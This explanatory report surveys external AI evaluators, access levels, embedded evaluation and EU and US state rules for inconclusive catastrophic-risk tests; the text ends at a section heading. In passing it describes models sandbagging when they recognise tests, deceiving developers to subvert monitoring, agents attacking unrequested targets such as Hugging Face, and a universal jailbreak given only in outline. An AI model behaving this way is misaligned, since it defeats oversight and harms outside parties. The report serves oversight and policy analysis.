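# What external AI evaluators should do when they cannot rule out catastrophic risk

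## What external evaluators do and why their results can be inconclusive

External AI evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI models, or check safety claims about them, but are not part of the developer, the company that trains and releases the model. Much of their work concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or comparable damage, for instance from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or from AI agents that escape human control. Developers run such tests too, but they have a commercial interest in the results, so an outside assessment is useful. That assessment is less informative when the evaluator has only a few days and limited access to the model. Often the evaluator then finds nothing alarming but still can't rule out the danger. There is no settled view on what evaluators owe after such a result, to whom, or how soon.

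### The evaluators and their terms

The best-known private evaluator is probably METR, a non-profit that studies what models can do on their own, reviews developers' risk assessments and investigates incidents. In August 2026 METR reported funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio specialises in biological risk. The UK and US governments have their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both began as "AI safety institutes". Under those earlier names, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The tests covered biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

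An evaluator may test a model or review a risk report, which is the developer's written argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Reviewing requires different material from testing. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

In most cases the developer invites the evaluator in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often take on outside assessments that no law requires. In those cases, the developer largely decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment as "relatively nascent" and says that outside work complements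 internal safety processes but does not replace them.

### A risk found, a risk excluded, and neither

Evaluators who test for a given danger can find a risk, rule one out on good grounds, or do neither. In the last case, the evaluation is inconclusive.

A finding of risk is the easiest of these results to defend. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability. Evaluators still need some judgement, because a test task is only a proxy for the real one, and a model that succeeds in the test may not succeed at the real task.

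Ruling out a dangerous capability is much harder than demonstrating one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way of telling whether a tester has drawn out its best performance. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where the evaluator only needs to know what an attacker could get from the model, and so must be better than the attacker at getting it. They think this is feasible in principle if evaluators have tools that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, and if nobody steals the model. They see no comparable route for a model that might act on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities its testers never discovered.

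An evaluator has good grounds for excluding a danger if its search would probably have found the danger had it been there. If excluding a danger required proving it impossible, every evaluation would be inconclusive. The more likely the tests are to catch a danger, the more a clean result lowers the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before testing an evaluator puts the chance that a model can seriously help with a biological weapon at 10%, and that its tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the ability nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it three times in ten, the chance falls only to about 7%. An evaluator could write "we found no evidence of serious help" in either case, even though the remaining risk is very different.

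Even a well-founded conclusion that rules out a risk can become outdated. UK AISI recommends further testing when a developer makes significant changes to a released system, such as adding web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

### Why an evaluation ends without an answer

Restricted access to the model is the most obvious cause of inconclusive results. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator learns little from a refusal about what the model knows. A version without that training removes this obstacle. The written reasoning a model produces while working towards an answer also helps, because the evaluator can use it to see whether the model failed at a task or held back. Without either, the evaluator has to guess what the model can do. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because, as Charnock and colleagues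 note, the range of possible inputs is too vast to sample efficiently, and the outcome depends on which techniques the evaluator happens to try.

A less obvious problem is that, without the developer's own test results, an evaluator cannot know whether its findings fit what the company has already seen. Attempts to fix this can be quite limited. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no information, but METR had to take it on trust.

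Lack of time can also make results inconclusive. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed, and can often find only obvious weaknesses. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The think tank IAPS says in *Evaluation Awareness* that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI all lack the time and model access that rigorous testing needs.

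Weak methods would remain a problem even with generous terms. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first score was one twentieth of what the model could achieve. Evaluators can also fail to test for a threat because they have not thought of it.

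The last cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear benign in them and behave differently after release. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence that the model is safe. Failing a task is also weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since it might be underperforming deliberately.

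A developer can remove some of these causes by giving evaluators access, documents and time, and if it declines, it is partly responsible for the resulting gap in the evidence. Other gaps remain even when the developer cooperates, because nobody has invented a method to close them. An evaluator that reports an inconclusive result should therefore say whether the developer withheld something or no adequate method exists, since the two problems call for different responses.

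### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide the part of an evaluation that a developer controls into access to the model, information about it, and time. They grade model access by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access opens the internals fully. The researchers combine model access, information, and time into three overall access levels, each of which includes the one before.

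| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with written reasoning, a version without refusal training, versions from earlier in training, and safety filters that can be switched off | Minimal: the standing instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; likely to catch only obvious weaknesses |
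| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words | Substantial: detailed descriptions of internal test methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | More targeted and reliable findings; a real stress test of safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of internal states, and fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator sets | Comprehensive: full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of the model's limits and of hidden behaviour |

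They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They also match the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, but the code is open-ended and the matching is their own interpretation.

Charnock and colleagues credit AL2 with longer evaluation windows than AL1, but the minimum is 20 business days for both, so the extra confidence has to come from deeper access. They based the levels on published reports, earlier literature and conversations with experts. They did not test them by giving different teams different access to the same model and comparing what they found. The ranking is plausible, but nobody has measured how much confidence each level adds. Ample access on one dimension also does not make up for too little on another. Some hidden flaws are very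 hard to find from outside even with the whole training dataset, and extensive documentation is of little use to a team with five days to read it. Still, the levels give evaluators a short way to report how limited their access was.

### The move inside the companies

Until recently, external evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Much also depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which tests of the model can't reveal. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The paper's main example is an incident from earlier in 2026 in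 which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. This happened well before the stage at which outsiders normally test.

The proposed remedy is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within the developer and have access close to that of employees. The idea gained momentum in September, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company permanently admit such a team. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others and cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

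The comparison with bank supervisors is accurate about where the evaluators work but misleading about their powers. A bank supervisor answers to a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. Within days, Karpf (2026) raised a broader form of this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

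OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" later the same month. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

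Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted before publication. Redactions could therefore leave a report with less evidence for its conclusions, even if Anthropic cannot block the report itself.

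OpenAI's version, which began in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, is narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks on site, takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment, and may ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish what it asked for and did not get. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Transluce says that none of this is comparable to employee-like access. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or it can establish the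 information independently.

Critics told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz's judgment that the pilot plausibly meets the accord but not the pledge seems fair. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* writing embedded evaluators into legislation, which would at least mean that developers no longer decide whether to invite them.

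### Duties, and a case to test them on

Embedding reduces the problem for the teams that get it, but other evaluators may have far less to work with. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has ten working days and ordinary user access to a model due for release in three weeks. It asks for the model's written reasoning and for a version without refusal training, and the developer refuses both requests. The evaluator's tests find nothing alarming, but they cannot rule out that the model could give serious help with biological weapons.

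These terms don't meet even AL1, which includes both of the things refused and allows twice as much time. If testing starts immediately, it will end about a week before the release.

The evaluator can tell the developer and stop there, or it can escalate, which means taking the concern beyond the people who commissioned the work, to the developer's board, a public authority or the public. An escalation duty is an obligation to do so under stated conditions. Where the obligation comes from makes a practical difference:

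- A legal duty comes from statute or regulation, and a court or regulator can enforce it.
- A contractual duty binds the evaluator and the developer because they agreed to it. Contracts may also merely permit escalation, or forbid it. Transluce's agreement lets it take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and the route it describes ends there.
- A professional duty comes from the standards of a trade. Financial auditors have a term, scope limitation, for evidence they needed and could not obtain, and rules on how to report it. AI evaluators have the beginnings of something similar in AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce plans to use when it documents its own conditions.
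- A moral duty needs no document. If a short warning could prevent many deaths at small cost, most people would say that the evaluator ought to give it, whatever its contract says.

An evaluator's obligations can conflict. The evaluator in the case may have signed a confidentiality clause that forbids disclosures it believes it should make, with no statute to settle the matter. It may also be wrong about the danger, in which case a public warning would do harm without helping anyone.

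There are four competing views on what the evaluator should do. The first is that it should report its doubts in full, but only to the developer, who knows the model best and can delay the release. The second is that it should publish what it could not check and why, so that nobody mistakes a limited test for evidence that the model is safe. The third is that it should have to notify a public authority once the doubt is serious enough. The fourth is that the organisation should have no duty to escalate, and the law should instead protect individuals at the evaluator or the developer who decide to speak out.

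## What the EU Code of Practice and American laws require

Neither the EU's code of practice nor the three American state laws on advanced AI require an external evaluator to warn anyone about a risk it could not rule out. Nearly all the duties fall on developers. Many of these duties arise only after an incident, but developers must also report when they release a model, and the American laws also require regular reports on the models they use internally. An inconclusive evaluation can reach a public authority through these reports, although the developer usually writes them.

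### The EU Code and who has signed it

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that describes one way to meet them. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the EU AI Act but can demonstrate compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose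 models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. All ten of its commitments bind "Signatories", meaning the developers who sign the Code, and evaluators are not among them.

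### When a developer must bring in outsiders

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must fully assess the model's systemic risks. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must run its own evaluations and, with two exemptions, also ensure that qualified independent evaluators run theirs.

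A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires meeting three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The reference model must have been through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the chapter came out. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A minor update could meet these conditions, but a new flagship model probably could not, because a substantial jump in capability would rule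 it out.

The other exemption is for developers that look for a qualified evaluator but fail to appoint one. They must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified the evaluators they identified. They may then proceed without an external evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exemption does not cover a developer that finds an evaluator but gives it too little to work with. That developer has to argue that what it provided was adequate.

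To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. It must also have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to access. This last condition is the nearest thing in the chapter to a standing obligation on evaluators, and it makes escalation harder.

### Access, time and staff

Under the European Commission's chapter, external evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the developer's internal testing teams:

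- **Access to the model.** This includes, "as appropriate", its internal states, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.
- **Information.** Evaluators should receive the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results, as far as the risk and the method call for them.
- **Time.** The chapter's example is at least 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most risks and methods.
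- **Computing power, staff and engineering support.** On staffing, the developer may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough people.

An evaluator should therefore be careful about giving that assurance. If it confirms that its team is large enough and later blames an inconclusive result on a lack of staff, the developer can point to the confirmation.

The words "as appropriate" and "for example" let a developer argue that a particular test did not need the model's written reasoning, or that a short test with an established method did not need 20 days. These arguments would be weak for an evaluation of biological weapons risk, where the main question is what the model could do without its refusal training. The chapter also requires evaluations to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which is difficult with ordinary user access if a determined attacker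 could remove the refusals.

The rules on access are firmer after release. Developers must then give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer may not retaliate against them and may delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. The rules on evaluations before release set no such limit.

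### What the AI Office learns, and when

Signatories must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. On external evaluation, the report must contain:

- a description of the access and other resources that the evaluators received;
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, with the evaluators keeping control over publication;
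- the reasons for choosing those evaluators or, if there were none, an explanation of which exemption applies;
- an account of whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead.

The developer must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

There is one exception to reporting by the developer alone. When the developer submits its report to the AI Office, it may arrange for the evaluators to send information about their access directly to the Office instead of describing that access itself. The developer chooses whether to use this option, and an evaluator is bound only if it agrees. The information must cover the access the evaluator received, but it need not include what the evaluator asked for and did not get, or how dangerous it thinks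 the model might be.

The European Commission's chapter does cover risks that nobody could rule out before harm occurs, but it leaves the decision to the developer. A signatory may release a model only if it has determined, with a safety margin, that the systemic risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation", where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. Under-elicitation is the main worry after an inconclusive evaluation. The developer must then justify its decision in the model report, describing the margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

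This is a real duty, but its weakness is that the developer chooses the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". One developer could delay a release because an external test was inconclusive, while another could decide that its internal tests were sufficient. Both would have to explain their decisions to the AI Office, but not necessarily before releasing the model to the public.

A developer must normally give the AI Office its model report by the time it releases the model. It may submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release and state whether and how external evaluators influenced it, but need not include the evaluators' own reports or the description of their access. The AI Office might therefore not see an evaluator's doubts in the evaluator's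 own words until three weeks after the release.

A later warning can still have some effect, because developers must update the model report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification, such as evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. An evaluator could provide those grounds by writing to the developer. The developer must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of its approval.

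### Serious incidents in the EU

The Code has much tighter deadlines for serious incidents. The time allowed depends on the harm, and starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of secure storage;
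- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The developer must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even if it is not certain. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

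An inconclusive test result triggers none of these deadlines, because no incident has occurred. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not, also has no reporting deadline of its own, although it may require the developer to update its model report. Developers must tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents. An evaluator could use such a channel, but the Code does not require it to.

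### California and New York

California's law has been the model for the other two states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit certain cyberattacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

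A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as a release, so it does not require a report.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it approaches the use of third-party evaluators, but doesn't require it to hire any. A developer that does hire one needs only to summarise the extent of the evaluator's involvement. It doesn't have to publish the evaluator's report, list the access it refused, or mention that the evaluator disagreed with its conclusions.

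Another provision, which may matter more for inconclusive evaluations, bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer would be taking a legal risk if it announced that outside experts had ruled out a danger when they had only failed to find it. The provision exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an evaluator sets out the limits of its work in writing before the release, this defence is harder to use, because the developer can no longer claim that it did not know about them.

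Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are confidential, and outside evaluators have no role in them.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: stealing or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that leads to death or injury.

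The fourth kind is an important exception because it requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count, so if an evaluator tests whether a model will deceive its developer and it does, the developer has nothing to report under this provision. But if an evaluator is testing a model's knowledge of biology and notices that the model has tricked the developer's monitoring system, the incident could well qualify. The 15 days would start when the developer discovered the incident, perhaps from the evaluator's report.

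Evaluators can also contact the state themselves. The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. It must review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public. The channel is for incidents, so an evaluator that has only failed to rule out a danger has none to report.

New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act's definitions and most of its duties follow California's, including the transparency report, the ban on misleading statements and the regular summaries on internal use. Developers report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A marked difference, according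 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The RAISE Act doesn't require audits either, but the new office may consider more reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers disclose what they refused to give an evaluator, without a new statute. It is less clear that the office could impose duties on evaluators, since the Act's existing duties all fall on developers.

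### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of the California and New York laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents.

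The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may insist on confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

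Here the law imposes a duty on the external auditor, which is unusual. The auditor "shall produce a report" that describes whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls, and sets out the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

This is still far from a duty to escalate. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the state. The agency and the attorney general may ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act contains no penalty for an auditor that leaves out something important.

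The audit also has a different purpose from an evaluation. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the statute's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. A developer with a dangerous model could pass its audit by following a weak framework. The auditor might still come across an inconclusive evaluation, for example when checking whether the developer described its risk assessments honestly.

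Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, these include rules on scope limitations, so an auditor may have to disclose the gap if a developer withholds documents. This is only an inference, because the legislature did not say which standards it meant, and accountants did not write theirs for AI models.

### Whether more audits are coming

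According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. In October 2026, CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

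In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and public bodies verify the companies' claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Strengthening the evaluation ecosystem seems more urgent when evaluations are inconclusive, because the state would learn more from better incident reports about harm that had already occurred, but not about dangers that evaluators were unable to check.

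Federal legislation could change all of these state requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace differing state ones. Each of the three states can also accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of some or all of its own requirements, but Illinois can do so only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

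### The rules side by side

In the table, "state laws" means SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 together.

| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Role of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: external evaluation | Signatory developers | Release of a model, unless exempt | Developer | Before release | Tests the model |
| EU Code: model report | Signatory developers | Release, or new grounds to doubt the justification for it | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Developer includes its report if available; may send access details directly |
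| EU Code: serious incidents | Signatory developers | Known or reasonably suspected harm or breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | May report; no duty |
| State laws: transparency report with risk summaries | Large developers | New or substantially modified model | Public | At or before release | Developer states how far it was involved |
| State laws: internal-use summaries | Large developers | Regular schedule | State office or agency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None |
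| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | Harm, or certain deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | May report as a member of the public |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | Same as SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | May report as a member of the public |
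| SB 315: critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | Same as SB 53 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | May report as a member of the public |
| SB 315: audit | Large developers; the auditor must write a report | Every year from 2028 | Developer, then the public and the state in redacted form | Developer publishes within 30 days of receiving it | None, unless hired as auditor |

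### The ten-day evaluation under these rules

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator has ten working days to test a model due for release in three weeks, and cannot rule out that the model could give serious help with biological weapons.

Suppose first that the developer has signed the EU Code and plans to release the model in Europe. The evaluator has half the time the Code gives as an example. Even if the evaluator could continue until release day, it would have only 15 business days, so the developer should have started the evaluation earlier or should postpone the release. The developer also refused to provide the model's written reasoning and a version without refusal training. The Code lists both as access to provide where appropriate, and both seem appropriate here. Unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer, or another evaluator had proper access, the developer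 has probably not met its commitment on external evaluation.

The Code does not require the evaluator to report to anyone. The developer must describe the evaluator's access in its model report, include the evaluator's own report if there is one and confidentiality allows, and explain why it considers the risk acceptable despite the weak test. Under these rules, the evaluator can help most by writing a clear report before the release that lists what it asked for, what the developer refused, and what it could not rule out as a result. If the evaluator gives only an oral briefing, there may be no report to pass on. Even a written report might not reach the AI Office until three weeks after the release, six weeks after testing began.

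The American laws offer less. There has been no critical safety incident, so the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines don't apply, and the evaluator has nothing that fits the public reporting channels. The state laws might not even count the danger as a catastrophic risk, because a risk that nobody has excluded is not necessarily "foreseeable and material". A large enough developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It might write that an independent organisation had tested the model for biological risk and found no evidence of serious help. This would be true, but readers would not learn about the ten days or the refusals. A court might find the statement misleading, though probably long after the release.

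From 2028, an Illinois auditor could find the omission when checking the developer's published summaries against its internal records. The audit is annual, so the model might already have been in use for many months.

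## The case for reporting to the developer alone

According to the first view, an evaluator owes the developer, its client, a full and candid report, and the developer decides what happens next. The evaluator should say that it could not rule out a catastrophic risk, explain why, and list the tests or access that would settle the question, even if the client would prefer a more favorable result. But it should not report its doubts to a regulator or the public. This is close to the current default, since the EU Code and the state laws don't require the evaluator to warn anyone else.

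Most of the published arguments for reporting to the developer alone come from developers and their industry body, which have an obvious interest in that arrangement, but some of the arguments are good.

### Why the developer should decide

The developer usually knows far more about the model than the evaluator does. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independence, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective. It adds that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on how the developer will deploy the model. An evaluator with ten days may know little about the developer's safety filters, account monitoring or any plan to limit the first release.

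The developer may have already settled a question that the evaluator can't answer. It has the version of the model without refusal training, the model's written reasoning and its own test results, and it may have ruled out the danger on good grounds weeks earlier. A public warning would then alarm people needlessly. This is probably the best argument for going to the developer first, but it assumes that the developer reasons well about its own evidence. That is not a safe assumption, since the Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments.

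The developer can also act fastest. It needs no legal power to postpone its own release and could do so the day the report arrives, whereas the EU's AI Office might not see the evaluator's report until three weeks after the release. Developers sometimes stop work for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI briefly paused some of its training to add safeguards, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. But OpenAI did so after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the pause is weak evidence that a developer would stop for a risk that an evaluator merely couldn't rule out.

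Confidentiality matters because some findings would be dangerous if published. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the attack only in outline. If an evaluator published a working version before the developer fixed the weakness, attackers could use it immediately. Evaluators may also see commercial secrets, and the Forum wants developers to give them only the information they need.

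This argument is weaker for inconclusive results. A statement such as "We could not exclude serious help with biological weapons, because the developer refused us two kinds of access" might encourage someone to try the model, but it contains no method and gives an attacker almost no useful information. It could also embarrass the developer, but that is a much less persuasive reason for silence.

The last argument is that a company will be more willing to show its unreleased models to evaluators who keep its secrets and don't surprise it. The Forum expects assessors to demonstrate that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. OpenAI gives evaluators access to public or production-ready models by default, and deeper access when a test needs it. It has shared its models' written reasoning with METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. If a public warning ended such an arrangement,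 the evaluator might prevent one doubtful release but lose access to several later models.

But an evaluator can keep a developer's secrets and still publish criticism of it. METR published a critical review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, and by October Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access. METR is unusually prominent, so a smaller evaluator might not be treated as well. Still, its experience suggests that developers can tolerate more candour than this argument implies.

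### What evaluators sign

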